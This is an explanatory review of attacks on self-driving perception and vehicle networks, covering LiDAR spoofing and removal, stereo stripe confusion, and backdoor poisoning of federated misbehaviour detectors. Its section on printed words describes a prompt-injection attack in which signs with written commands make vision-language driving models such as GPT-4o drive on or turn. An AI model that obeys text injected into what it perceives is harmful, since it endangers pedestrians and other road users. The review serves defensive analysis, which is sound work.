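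Random noise caused the undefended detector to miss 37% of stop signs, while the strongest gradient attack caused it to miss only 11%. In most other experiments, noise is far weaker than a gradient attack of the same size, so the noise here was probably larger, but the paper does not give the size of either. The team also appears to have computed the attack images before adding the defences. An adaptive attacker would recompute them with the defence in place, so the figures in the table are best read as upper limits on the protection.

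### Printed words as instructions

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. One such system, DriveLM, uses images from six cameras to answer a series of questions about the scene, such as whether there is a pedestrian ahead, before it chooses an action. Because the model can read text in images, an attacker can try to influence it by placing words in the cameras' view.

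A sticker attack makes a network misread a stop sign. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that uses signs with written commands. The model reads the words correctly but wrongly treats them as instructions it should follow, even though they come from a stranger. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model processes.

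Wording alone is not always enough. In one scene with pedestrians on a crossing, a sign reading "Proceed" had no effect in one pair of colours and made the model drive on in another. The researchers therefore search for the text and its appearance together. If I_1 to I_n are known images of a scene, the attacker looks for the sign π that solves:

maximise the number of images i for which f(p, g(I_i, π)) = y_i

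Here g inserts the sign into the image, p is the system's normal text prompt, and y_i is the action the attacker wants. The search needs no gradient. A second language model first proposes short phrases, then uses the results of earlier attempts to propose new ones, until it has a list of about ten. An optimiser then samples combinations of phrase, letter colour and background colour, keeps the ones that work best, and concentrates later samples around them. The attacker must be able to query the model and is assumed to know the system's prompt.

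With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the attack on DriveLM succeeded in 81.8% of cases. On images that the search had not used, the rate was 81.9%, compared with 2.1% without a sign. With the smaller open model InternVL, the rate on such images was 51.3%, but InternVL chose the attacker's action in 33.1% of cases even without a sign. Much of its apparent vulnerability was therefore ordinary error. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's higher rate on new images to its better text recognition, an ability that helps defend against sticker attacks.

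The choice of words mattered more than the colours. Attacks meant to make the car proceed succeeded against GPT-4o 58% of the time with a phrase chosen at random from the list and optimised colours, 66% with plain colours averaged over all the phrases, and 84% with both optimised. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in the examples shown, which could make an attack less obvious to passers-by. In one example, the model's output listed the pedestrians in front of the car but still included a command to turn left, with the traffic signal and road markings given as reasons.

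The researchers also tested printed signs with small robot cars. One robot blocked another's path, with the sign either on the blocking robot or beside it. GPT-4o's answer was to move forward in 87.8% of cases with the sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with it alongside, compared with 4.3% without a sign. For InternVL, the rates were 54.3% and 42.1%, compared with 17.4% without a sign. One GPT-4o answer included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, followed by the conclusion, based on the sign, that it was safe. The team scored the models' answers to photographs from the robot's camera, so these rates do not measure actual collisions.

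None of these tests involved a production vehicle. The DriveLM tests used recorded street images with the sign added digitally, and the models were general-purpose ones not specially trained for driving. The only closed-loop test used a simulated drone, which a sign diverted to an unsafe roof in 92% of runs. A separate collision check could stop a car from driving into an obstacle, whatever the language model's output. Such a check would be less useful against a command to turn into a clear but forbidden road.

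### Random sampling and untested defences

Language models usually choose each word at random from a list of likely ones, so DriveLM with such a model can give different answers to the same question about the same image. The sign readers and steering networks always give the same output for the same input. Burbano and colleagues ran DriveLM eleven times on each unaltered image and took the most common answer as the correct one. They did not vary the amount of randomness, so they could not tell from their results whether more randomness makes the attack easier or harder.

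Sampling should help an attacker who needs only one wrong answer and hinder one who needs several in a row. Suppose a sign fools the model on each query with probability 0.8, independently of the other queries. If the car queries the model five times while it waits at a crossing and moves off at the first "proceed" answer, the attack succeeds in 99.97% of cases. If the attacker needs five wrong answers in a row, it succeeds in only 33%. Memory has a similar effect, helping attacks that show a false sign and hindering those that hide a real one.

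A defender could query the model several times and follow the majority answer. With three queries, this would raise the attack's success from 80% to about 90%, because most answers already favour the attacker. If the sign worked only 20% of the time, the majority vote would reduce its success to about 10%. Both calculations treat the success rate as the chance of success in a single scene. An average of about 80% could also come from a sign that always works in four scenes out of five and never in the fifth, and then repeated queries would make no difference. Randomness also makes it harder to find an effective sign, because the attacker has to repeat queries to tell whether a sign works reliably or succeeded by chance.

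Burbano and colleagues propose three kinds of defence but test none. Filters could look for instructions in the image or for signs of an injected prompt in the model's answer. Further training could teach the model not to follow instructions that appear in images. A third approach would extend existing methods that prove a model's answer cannot change when an attacker alters a limited part of the image.

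The defences that Chen and colleagues tested offer little help, since any filter strong enough to make the attacker's words illegible would also make real signs illegible. In drone tests with GPT-4o, the attack still succeeded in 72–80% of cases after the team added simulated rain to the images. Ignoring all text would block the attack, but the car would then also ignore a temporary sign held up by a road worker. Not every legitimate sign on a public road can carry proof of who put it there, either. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the model has to judge whether an instruction suits the situation, which is much harder than reading it.

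### Stripes and stereo depth

Some patterns can mislead a camera system without any words or a search for a network's weak points. In September 2026, researchers at the University of Florida reported that striped patterns can defeat distance estimation by stereo cameras. Stereo vision compares the images from two cameras mounted side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one, and the system converts this shift into a distance:

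Z = F·B / s

Z is the distance, F is the focal length in pixels, B is the spacing between the cameras and s is the shift in pixels. For example, if F is 1,000 pixels and B is 0.3 metres, an object 30 metres away shifts by 10 pixels.

To measure the shift, the software has to find the same point in both images. Evenly spaced vertical stripes look alike, so the software can match a stripe in one image to the wrong stripe in the other. If the stripes are 5 pixels apart in the image, shifts of 5, 10 and 15 pixels fit equally well, and the object could be 60, 30 or 20 metres away.

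Driving closer does not resolve the ambiguity. If the real spacing of the stripes is w, a match that is wrong by k stripes gives the distance

Z′ = Z · B / (B + k·w)

The ratio of Z′ to Z is the same at every distance. With the example's stripe spacing of 0.15 metres, a mismatch of one stripe always makes the object appear either twice as far away or a third closer. As the car approaches, the shift and the spacing of the stripes in the image both grow.

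This ambiguity affects hand-written matching software as well as learned models, and adversarial training would not supply the missing information. The outer edges of the striped surface still have only one correct match, so software that uses a wide enough area of the image can often recover the distance. Radar and LiDAR can also measure the distance independently, because the painted pattern does not affect how long a radio or laser pulse takes to return.

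## False laser returns and LiDAR obstacle detection

An attacker can falsify the distances a LiDAR measures by sending laser pulses to the sensor. Painted stripes do not affect these distances, and a vehicle that shares false LiDAR data by radio leaves the victim's own measurements intact.

### Distance from travel time

A LiDAR fires a short infrared pulse in a known direction and measures the time t until the reflection arrives. The pulse travels to the object and back at the speed of light c, so the distance is:

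d = c · t / 2

Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so an error of one nanosecond in the round-trip time moves a point by 15 cm. The reflection from a car 30 m away arrives after 200 nanoseconds. If a stronger pulse from an attacker arrives after 133 nanoseconds, the LiDAR places the point at 20 m instead. The LiDAR takes the point's direction from where it was aiming, so an attacker can move the point nearer or farther but not sideways.

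A LiDAR sensor builds a point cloud by measuring laser reflections from many directions. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) points out that when no reflection returns, the system assumes no object is there. An attacker can exploit this by suppressing the reflections from a real object.

### From points to boxes

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) studies three kinds of neural network that find cars in a point cloud. Bird's-eye-view networks project the points onto a grid seen from above, score each cell and group neighbouring cells into objects. Voxel networks divide the space into blocks or columns and learn a summary of the points in each. Point-wise networks propose boxes based on individual points and then refine them. All three give each box a confidence score,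 and the driving software ignores those below a threshold.

A detector has to recognise some cars from very few points. The number of points on a car falls with the square of its distance, so a car that returns 2,000 points at 6 m returns only about 80 at 30 m. A car half hidden behind a van also returns few. The training data contain both cases, so the network learns that a small cluster can be a car. But it does not learn that a car 6 m ahead, with nothing in front of it, should return far more points. A few dozen false points can therefore be enough to make the detector report a car that isn't there.

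### Relayed, timed and optimised points

Petit and colleagues demonstrated LiDAR spoofing in 2015 by catching the sensor's pulses and sending them back from another place. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) notes the low cost of their attack. If the relay stands at distance a and adds a delay τ, the false point appears at:

d = a + c · τ / 2

The delay cannot be negative, so a relayed point never appears nearer than the relay itself. A real car would therefore have more reason to brake for the attacker's equipment than for the false object.

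Shin and colleagues overcame this limit in 2017 by predicting the LiDAR's pulses. The Velodyne VLP-16 they attacked fires on a fixed schedule, so an attacker who detects one pulse with a light sensor can work out when the next ones will fire. The attacker can then fire a laser early enough to make a false point appear between the attacker and the LiDAR. Shin and colleagues could control only about ten such points.

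Later teams controlled more points, but a learned detector ignores most clusters placed without regard to how it works. Cao, Xiao and colleagues therefore searched for an effective arrangement in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019). Their attack, Adv-LiDAR, solves:

minimise L(x ⊕ T), subject to T ∈ A

Here x is the real point cloud, T is the set of false points, and ⊕ merges the two. A is the set of arrangements the equipment can produce, and the loss L falls as the detector's confidence in an obstacle rises. With 60 false points, the attack succeeded about 75% of the time against the driving software Baidu Apollo. The detector classified every successful false obstacle as a vehicle, although the search did not require this.

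The team tested the optimised points on a 30-second recording of local roads, not on a moving car. The recording came from a different LiDAR model from the VLP-16 used in the laboratory tests. The attack required full access to the detector and transferred poorly to other detectors. When Sun and colleagues optimised 20 sets of points against a later version of Apollo, none fooled either of two other detectors.

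### Cars that violate occlusion

Sun and colleagues asked why 60 laser points could pass for a nearby car, which should return about 2,000. They took the points of 100 partly hidden cars from real recordings and moved them to an open space 5 to 8 m ahead. All three detectors still found every car, and their confidence almost always changed by less than 10%. The same happened when they moved 100 cars that had been more than 30 m away. In one example, 38 points were enough to fool all three detectors.

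These false cars are physically impossible. A real car can return few points when something hides it, but nothing stood in front of these. A real car's surface would also stop the laser, yet most rays passed through the false cars and hit objects behind them. Because the detectors shared this weakness, an attacker could copy the points of a partly hidden car without knowing which detector the victim used. With more than 60 points, this succeeded in over 80% of cases on each detector. Most tests added the points digitally to recordings, and the tests with a laser were only preliminary.

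Adversarial training, which retrained two of the detectors on scenes with false cars, reduced the attack's success only from 83.6% to 70.1% for one and from 88.3% to 79.7% for the other. It also reduced average precision on the hardest real cars, many of them partly hidden, by more than 10%. The detectors had to reject small clusters of points that were false cars while still accepting similar clusters that were partly hidden real cars.

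The team's defence, CARLO, checks for occlusion by measuring how much of a detected box is empty space that laser rays have crossed, and how many rays passed through the box and returned from behind it. If a box spans 2,000 rays and only 60 end in false points, up to 1,940 rays are evidence that no car is there. CARLO reduced the attack's average success rate to 5.5%. A redesigned network, SVF, reduced it to 2.3% by first processing the scene from the sensor's viewpoint, where it is easiest to tell which objects hide others.

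An attacker with enough false points can get past CARLO's occlusion check by creating a fake car that is consistent with the physics of occlusion. Sun and colleagues expected CARLO to withstand adaptive attacks because an attacker cannot change the physics, but they assumed a limit of 200 false points across 10 degrees, based on their own equipment. Three years later, a better laser set-up placed more than 6,000 points across 80 degrees on a VLP-16, enough to cover the whole visible surface of a nearby car.

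### False distances that agree with the camera

A camera offers another check, because it sees an empty road where the false points suggest a car. In 2022 Hallyburton and colleagues found a way to keep the two sensors in agreement. A camera with focal length F shows a point at sideways offset X and distance Z at the horizontal position:

u = F · X / Z

If X and Z both double, u stays the same. An object's position in the camera image therefore doesn't determine how far away it is along the line of sight, and a LiDAR attacker can move false points along that line. The attack places false points in front of or behind a real car that the camera can see, within the same pyramid-shaped region of the camera's view. It is named after this region, a frustum, which is a pyramid without its tip.

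Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the frustum attack worked on six kinds of perception system, some using only LiDAR and others adding a camera. It also got past CARLO, SVF and a third defence that examines the shadows objects cast in the point cloud. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, a few false points can shift a car's perceived position by several metres, which could make adaptive cruise control respond to a speed change that never happened.

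The attack cannot create a car on an empty road, and the size of the car in the image limits it further. If false points make a car 20 m away appear to be 14 m away, its size in the image would imply a width of 1.26 m instead of its actual 1.8 m. A size check could catch that, but making the same car appear at 55 m instead of 60 m would imply a width of 1.65 m, which is plausible for a small car.

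### Making real objects disappear

Hiding a real object is usually more dangerous than faking one, because the self-driving vehicle may not brake. In 2017, Shin and colleagues blinded a LiDAR with a strong continuous beam, but they could hide only a metal plate of about 40 by 40 cm for less than four seconds. In 2021, Hau and colleagues instead added up to 200 false points inside a real car's bounding box. Real cars return points from their surface, so the unusual pattern made the detector miss the car.

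The physical removal attack, which another team published in 2023, removes an obstacle's points from the LiDAR data without confusing the detector. LiDARs commonly discard very short distances because they measure them badly. The VLP-16's limit is 1 m, which corresponds to a return after 6.7 nanoseconds. The attacker sends false returns that arrive even earlier, so the LiDAR discards the points that belonged to a pedestrian or a car. The team removed about 4,000 points this way.

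Each of these timed attacks requires the attacker to know when the LiDAR will fire. A high-frequency removal attack removes that requirement by sending so many pulses that one arrives during every measurement. If the attacker sends f pulses a second, the false distances scatter randomly between zero and c/(2f), where c is the speed of light. At a million pulses a second, the false points appear anywhere up to 150 m away and no longer show the object's shape.

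### Random timing and marked pulses

Newer LiDARs have features that interfere with these attacks. Shin and colleagues proposed randomising the pulses as a defence in 2017, but manufacturers introduced such features mainly to stop neighbouring LiDARs from disturbing one another. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) measured the features' effect on security in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, which studied three first-generation LiDARs and six newer ones. Five of the newer sensors randomise the time between pulses. The sixth marks its pulses, apparently by sending them in pairs and accepting only returns with the right interval between them.

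Random timing stops an attacker from placing points precisely, because the attacker no longer knows when the measurement began. If the firing time varies over a range of 300 nanoseconds, the false point can miss its intended distance by up to 45 m. The physical removal attack failed on all the newer sensors for the same reason. Even among older sensors, the team could inject a chosen pattern only on the VLP-16, although the main injection studies before 2023 had assumed that attackers could do this. Another Velodyne model fires two lasers at once, so a false pulse always creates two points at the same distance.

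Some detectors can still mistake an imprecise cluster of false returns for a car. The team simulated injection attacks on one detector design trained on five datasets. The last column averages the results for the random timing of the five sensors.

| Training data | Success with fixed timing | Success with random timing |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |
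| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |

The detectors trained on Lyft and nuScenes can recognise a car from as few as ten points. Attackers can therefore fool them easily with false points but struggle to hide a real car, since a few surviving points are enough to detect it. The Waymo and Apollo versions showed the opposite pattern. Adjusting only a detector's sensitivity reduces one weakness but worsens the other.

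Sato and colleagues recommend as much random variation in timing as possible, but their results do not consistently support this. On the KITTI-trained version, the attack succeeded in 2% of cases with the smallest variation and 60% with the largest. They counted any detected box that overlapped the target area at all as a success, so widely scattered points may have produced successes by accident.

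The high-frequency removal attack still worked against random timing because it does not depend on predicting when the LiDAR fires. Outdoors, it hid five real cars from Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds. In a simulation, a car drove at 40 km/h towards a stationary one. When the attack began at least 18 m before the obstacle, all ten runs ended in a collision, whether the simulated sensor had fixed or random timing. When it began at 10 m, almost none did, presumably because the car was already braking. Random timing reduced the attack's success against the detectors by 35% on average, but did not clearly protect against collisions.

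Pulse marking worked much better against removal. In the simulation, the car with the marking sensor never collided, although the attack could still make its detector miss the obstacle in up to 32% of cases. Software that tracks objects between frames can compensate for such misses, as sign recognition does when it remembers a sign. Marking did little against injection. About 100 false points still matched the interval by chance, so marking lowered the success of false cars by only 3% on average.

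A more complicated mark would let fewer false pulses through, but eye safety limits the total light a LiDAR can emit. Dividing the same energy among N pulses reduces the range to roughly 1/√N of the original, so using four pulses instead of one would halve it.

### Tests at driving speed

Until 2025, researchers had tested these attacks only on stationary sensors or slow vehicles, at speeds of up to 5 km/h and ranges of up to 15 m. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues extended the tests to 60 km/h and 110 m in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. Because a LiDAR constantly emits light, the team could locate it with an infrared camera and steer their lasers towards it. The parts for the main attack equipment cost about $2,300, and the team also used laboratory instruments worth about five times as much.

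The team also developed a response to pulse marking. A LiDAR accepts a return if its interval matches the mark within some tolerance T_α. If the attacker's pulses are T_A apart, the chance of a match is approximately:

p = min(1, T_α / T_A)

Pulses spaced ten times as far apart as the tolerance get through 10% of the time, and pulses no farther apart than the tolerance always do. Firing that fast overheats the laser, so the adaptive version fires only while the LiDAR scans the object the attacker wants to hide, leaving the laser off for about 97% of each scan. The attacker needs to know only roughly where the LiDAR is pointing, and can work this out from its steady rotation even if the exact pulses are unpredictable.

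In the road tests, a car with a LiDAR on its roof drove towards a pedestrian standing 2 m beside the lane. The table gives the share of cases in which the detector missed the pedestrian, with and without an attack at 60 km/h. The attack was the ordinary high-frequency one for the sensor with random timing and the adaptive one for the marking sensor.

| Distance to pedestrian | Random timing, no attack | Random timing, attack | Marked pulses, no attack | Marked pulses, attack |
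|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The result for random timing is strong evidence of danger. A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 m to stop, even with no reaction time, and the attack hid the pedestrian almost completely until the car was that close. For the marking sensor, the evidence is strong only at longer distances, because between 20 and 30 m the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack. Sato and colleagues attribute the attack's weaker performance near the pedestrian to their equipment sometimes failing to pick up the LiDAR's light, but the detector's own misses make it hard to measure the attack's effect there.

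No driving software controlled the car in these runs. In a separate closed-loop test, a small automated vehicle running the open-source software Autoware.ai drove at 5 km/h towards an inflatable SUV. It normally stopped 7 m short, but under the high-frequency attack it hit the SUV. At 15 km/h, it stopped for a false wall and stayed there as long as the attack continued. The vehicle carried an older LiDAR without random timing or marking. The team informed companies that use LiDAR in automated cars before publishing, but did not test the proprietary sensors of robotaxi operators such as Waymo, which may have their own protection.

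### Failures of the sensor and failures of the model

In the crash into the inflatable car, Autoware.ai used a fixed rule, not a learned detector, to group neighbouring points, and the attack had removed most of the target's points. Retraining a network would not help in such a case, because the points are lost before the network receives the data. The defence has to protect the measurement or detect that the measurement has failed.

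High-frequency removal leaves an obvious trace because it fills the affected area with random points that rarely occur in normal scans. A car could detect these points and slow down, though it still could not identify what is in the noisy area. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) tries to recover the scene from the full record of the light that the sensor received. A LiDAR normally reduces this record to a few distances, but the full record may still contain the real echo when the attacker's stronger pulse has replaced that echo in the point cloud.

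In other attacks, the sensor measures correctly but the model misinterprets the data. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes a specially shaped object on a car's roof that hid the whole car from LiDAR perception in 80% of cases. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, used a physical object to attack camera and LiDAR perception simultaneously. The laser returns in these attacks are genuine, so random timing and pulse marking have no effect. Better training or a different detector might help.

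The sparse false cars appeared only because the sensor accepted foreign pulses and the model accepted too few points as a car. Either random pulse timing or an occlusion check can stop such an attack, but fixing only the sensor leaves the model's weakness open to other methods. *SoK* (2022), a review of attacks on robotic vehicles, notes that lasers, shaped objects and carefully placed ordinary objects can all produce the same misleading points.

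Comparing LiDAR with another sensor can reveal failures of either kind, provided the system keeps each sensor's evidence separate. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) proposes a monitor that estimates how likely a disagreement between sensors is, and suggests letting each sensor track objects independently before combining the tracks. In *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), Nagata, Koide and colleagues apply a similar idea to cars that use LiDAR to work out their own position. Their defence compares the LiDAR's estimate with motion sensors inside the vehicle, which a laser cannot influence. Combining sensors also gives attackers another target. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on perception, illustrates this with a simulated attack that deceives infrared and LiDAR sensing together.

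### Mirrors and tape on the sensor

Even if random timing and marking make false pulses harder to use, an attacker can redirect the LiDAR's own pulses with mirrors, as Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) did in *Seeing is Deceiving*. Suppose a mirror 15 m ahead deflects a pulse to a wall 10 m from the mirror. The light travels 25 m each way, so the LiDAR reports a point 25 m straight ahead and nothing at the mirror. The returning pulse has the right timing and mark because the LiDAR sent it.

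In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented another way to mislead LiDAR in *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*. Laskov (2026) explains in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attacker puts special tape over the LiDAR or the camera. Judging by the name, the tape changes the apparent direction of incoming light. If it bent the light by 2 degrees, an object 30 m away would appear about 1 m to the side, far enough to put a car near the edge of the wrong lane. A laser attacker can change only the distance of a point, so the tape would introduce a new kind of error as well as a new means of attack.

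Unlike someone using a roadside laser, the attacker has to touch the vehicle, but doesn't need to track it while it moves, aim at its sensor or match its pulses. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable attack on cameras that uses scratches on the lens. Neither attack shows that criminals have changed their methods in response to better LiDARs, but both would remain possible even if pulse protection became perfect.

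Defending against tape depends partly on limiting access to the sensors and inspecting them. A robotaxi operator can check its sensors at the depot, while a private owner may not notice a clear film for weeks. The car could also compare its sensors. If tape on the LiDAR shifted everything it measures in the same direction, the objects it detects would no longer line up with the camera's. An attacker who taped both sensors to produce matching shifts could pass that check, though the car's position on a detailed map or the direction of its own motion might still reveal the error.

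## When learned defences make the threat worse, and when they do not

If an attacker knows the system, the defender can make part of it unpredictable, as LiDAR makers do by randomising pulse timing. A small game-theoretic model shows when this helps and what the defender gives up.

### A threshold the attacker cannot predict

Suppose a misbehaviour detector raises an alarm when a reported position is more than 10 metres from the expected one. An attacker who knows this threshold can report a position that is wrong by 9.99 metres every time. If each undetected metre of error is worth one point, the attacker gains almost 10 points per report.

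Now let the detector draw a new threshold for each attempt, with every value from 5 to 15 metres equally likely. The attacker knows the range but not the draw. An error of x metres within this range passes with probability (15 − x)/10. If an alarm costs the attacker c points, the expected gain is:

x · (15 − x)/10 − c · (x − 5)/10

When the penalty for an alarm, c, is at most 5 points, the attacker's best error is x = (15 − c)/2 metres. With no penalty, this is 7.5 metres, which passes without an alarm three times in four and earns the attacker an expected 5.6 points. With a penalty of 5 points, it is 5 metres, which never triggers an alarm and earns 5 points.

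An attacker who can retry without penalty does much better. A single attempt with an error of 12 metres passes with probability 0.3, but at least one of five such attempts passes with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83. If one success is enough, five attempts at about 11.3 metres earn an expected 10.2 points, slightly more than the fixed threshold allowed. If the attacker loses 5 points for each alarm, an attempt at 12 metres earns an expected 0.1 points (0.3 · 12 − 0.7 · 5), and retrying up to five times raises this to only 0.3.

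Randomness therefore helps most when a failed attack has consequences for the attacker. An insider who sends false safety messages risks losing their certificates. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign loses nothing when a car reads the sign correctly, and gets another attempt with the next car. The high-frequency attack on LiDAR also relies on repeated attempts, and defeats random pulse timing by making one at every measurement.

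The effect of a defence also depends on how long the encounter lasts. *Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses* (2014) modelled attackers who learn to break into a system that keeps switching between software platforms. Switching between very different platforms worked best in short encounters, when the attacker had little time to develop new methods. A roadside attacker has only a short encounter with a passing car, but an attacker who owns a copy of the detector can spend as long as they like developing methods against it.

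The defender's unpredictability causes false alarms for honest drivers. The table compares four rules when an honest car's satellite receiver is off by 8 metres and attackers lose nothing if an attack fails.

| Threshold | Attacker's best expected gain | Chance of an alarm for the honest car |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10 m | Almost 10 | 0% |
| Drawn from 10–20 m | 10 | 0% |
| Drawn from 5–15 m | 5.6 | 30% |
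| Fixed at 5.6 m | Almost 5.6 | 100% |

Drawing the threshold at random from 10 to 20 metres does not help the defender, so the benefit of the 5–15 metre range comes from its lower, stricter thresholds. A fixed threshold of 5.6 metres would limit a single attempt just as well, but it would flag the honest car every time. In this example, randomness gives the defender a better trade-off between security and false alarms, but only if the attacker cannot keep retrying.

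### The advantage of committing first

In this game, which game theorists call a Stackelberg game, the defender chooses a rule and the attacker studies it before acting. The model suits cars well because anyone can buy one and examine it. An attacker can learn the exact limit if the defender commits to a fixed threshold, but only the odds if the defender commits to a random draw.

Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026), in *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, analyse a game in which both sides choose at the same time. An attack succeeds with probability r_A against an undefended detector and r_D against a defended one. It costs the attacker c_A, and the defence costs c_D. If c_A lies between r_D and r_A, attacking pays only when there is no defence. If the defence also costs less than the reduction in attack success it brings, neither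 side has a fixed best choice, and each has to mix:

probability of attack = c_D / (r_A − r_D)

probability of defence = (r_A − c_A) / (r_A − r_D)

For example, if r_A is 0.8, r_D is 0.1, c_A is 0.3 and c_D is 0.14, the attacker attacks 20% of the time and the defender defends 71% of the time. The attacker's expected payoff is zero, and the defender's expected loss is 0.16.

If the defender could instead commit publicly to defending 72% of the time, an attacker would on average lose slightly more than they gained, so a rational attacker would not attack. The defender's only loss would then come from running the defence, and would average 0.10. Committing first helps here because it deters attacks, whereas the simultaneous game only makes them less frequent.

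This works only if attackers know and believe the odds, so a manufacturer would have to publish them or let an auditor confirm them. The individual draws, however, must stay secret. Software usually generates "random" numbers from a starting value using a deterministic formula, and an attacker who extracts both from a control unit can predict every draw.

### What would count as a worse threat

A defence can fail against a skilled attacker and still leave road users safer than before. To judge whether it does, write the expected harm over a year as:

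H = N · s · h + F

Total harm is N · s · h + F, where N is the number of attempted attacks, s is the share that succeed, h is the average harm of a success, and F is the harm from false alarms and other side effects of the defence. The threat grows if more people attack, if each success does more harm, or if attacks become cheaper, which tends to raise N. A learned detector is meant to lower s. If it lowers s from 1 to 0.1, N · h would have to grow more than tenfold, or F become large, for the detector to do more harm than good.

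A lower success rate also makes attacks less worthwhile, so N normally falls along with s. Anyone arguing against a learned defence therefore has to show specifically how it raises N, h or F.

### Alarms and revocation as weapons

False alarms are the most direct side effect. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of honest messages, a car with 100 neighbours, each sending ten messages a second, would raise one false alarm a second even without an attacker. If one message in 10,000 were false and the detector caught 95% of those, only about 9% of its alarms would be correct.

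If all 100 neighbours run the detector, each honest car is also falsely accused once a second on average, or 600 times in ten minutes. An authority that revoked certificates after a fixed number of reports would soon revoke nearly everyone's. Agreement among the reports would also be weak evidence of misbehaviour, because identical deterministic detectors make the same mistakes when they receive the same messages. One odd but honest message could produce 100 accusations at once.

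*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018) describes the American design, in which the misbehaviour authority looks for patterns across many reports and investigates before it revokes a device. In the protocols that *Formal Analysis of V2X Revocation Protocols* (2017) examines, a revoked vehicle deletes all the pseudonyms it uses to sign messages. Other cars would then ignore its warnings, including a true one about hard braking around a bend.

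An attacker could try to get an honest car revoked. *A New Security Mechanism for Vehicular Communication Networks* (2012) proposed an early scheme in which a roadside unit requests revocation once nearly half the vehicles in range have accused a sender. The scheme estimates the number of vehicles from the number of lanes, the radio range and the spacing between cars. Two lanes, a range of 300 metres and a car every 30 metres give 20 vehicles, so about ten accusations are enough. On a quiet road with four vehicles, two would be enough. The scheme adds the time of sending to each accusation to stop an attacker from copying one and sending it repeatedly until the count is high enough.

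Current report formats make accusations harder to fabricate because each report includes the suspicious message and its signature, so an accuser cannot invent a message that the accused car never sent. But some checks compare the message with the accuser's own sensor readings, which a malicious accuser can falsify. A car with several valid pseudonyms could also pose as several witnesses unless the authority can tell that the pseudonyms belong to the same car. An attacker who instead disturbs an honest car's satellite receiver needs no false reports, because other cars will report its wrong positions in good faith.

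The harm also depends on what follows an alarm. In *Machine learning could protect AV systems from cyberattacks*, Vardi, who heads a company that sells automotive security, describes in-vehicle detectors that trigger safety systems when they notice abnormal behaviour. Vardi warns that such a detector must distinguish an attack from an owner's own software modifications. A false alarm does little harm if it only produces a log entry, but if alarms stop the car, the detector gives an attacker who can cause false alarms a new way to stop cars.

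Small gradient-based changes easily caused false alarms in a single VehiGAN critic. They rarely did so on the CAN bus, but an attacker there could cause false alarms with a crude forgery instead.

### Poisoned retraining

Traffic and attacks change, so manufacturers have good reason to retrain detectors on data from the road, even though this exposes them to poisoning.

In *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Demir, Erpek and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on a misbehaviour detector. They simulated 100 vehicles with an extended version of the VeReMi dataset, and 94 of them had their own data. Each trained a small neural network to recognise messages from a flooding attack. The vehicles then sent their networks' parameters to their neighbours and averaged what they received, without a central server.

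To plant a backdoor, the attacker set the position in some malicious training messages to (0, 0) and relabelled those messages as benign, so that later malicious messages claiming this position would pass undetected. The team tested the attack on one vehicle that trained alone and on the network that trained together.

| Training | What the attacker poisoned | Malicious messages with the trigger that passed |
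|---|---|---|
| One vehicle alone | Nothing | 1.5% |
| One vehicle alone | 1% of its data | 8% |
| One vehicle alone | 3% of its data | 83% |
| One vehicle alone | 10% of its data | 94% |
| Shared | 10–20% of the data in 10 vehicles | Just over 20% |
| Shared | 10–20% of the data in 70 vehicles | 90% |

Demir and colleagues conclude that shared training makes the detector more resilient, because the attacker has to compromise many vehicles to match the success rate of poisoning one vehicle that trains alone. But poisoning an isolated vehicle harms only that vehicle. If ten vehicles trained alone, each with 10% of its data poisoned, and all behaved like the one tested, the attack's average success rate across the 94 vehicles would be about 11%. Shared training weakened the attack in each compromised vehicle but roughly doubled that average, because it spread the backdoor to vehicles the attacker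 never touched.

The detector was also weak before the attack. When a single vehicle trained it on clean data, it missed about 27% of ordinary malicious messages and flagged 15% of benign ones. An attacker might therefore reasonably skip the backdoor and send ordinary malicious messages.

Relabelling malicious messages as benign required more access. When the attacker relabelled all such messages in 25 vehicles, the shared detector missed 54–56% of malicious messages, rising to 67–70% with 47 vehicles and 84–86% with 70. (The published table gives 81% for one of the 47-vehicle cases, but two columns appear to be swapped in that row, since the probabilities add up to one only when the columns are switched.) *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) reports a related experiment in which flipping all labels in 70 vehicles reduced accuracy to 53%, close to guessing,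 and the damage spread through neighbours to vehicles several radio links away.

An attacker can also corrupt the training data without changing its labels. In Sagduyu and colleagues' attack, compromised vehicles overwrite the most informative values in 10% of their honest messages with extremes typical of malicious ones. The detector learns that honest messages can contain such values. Its accuracy on unaltered data hardly changes, so routine tests don't reveal the attack.

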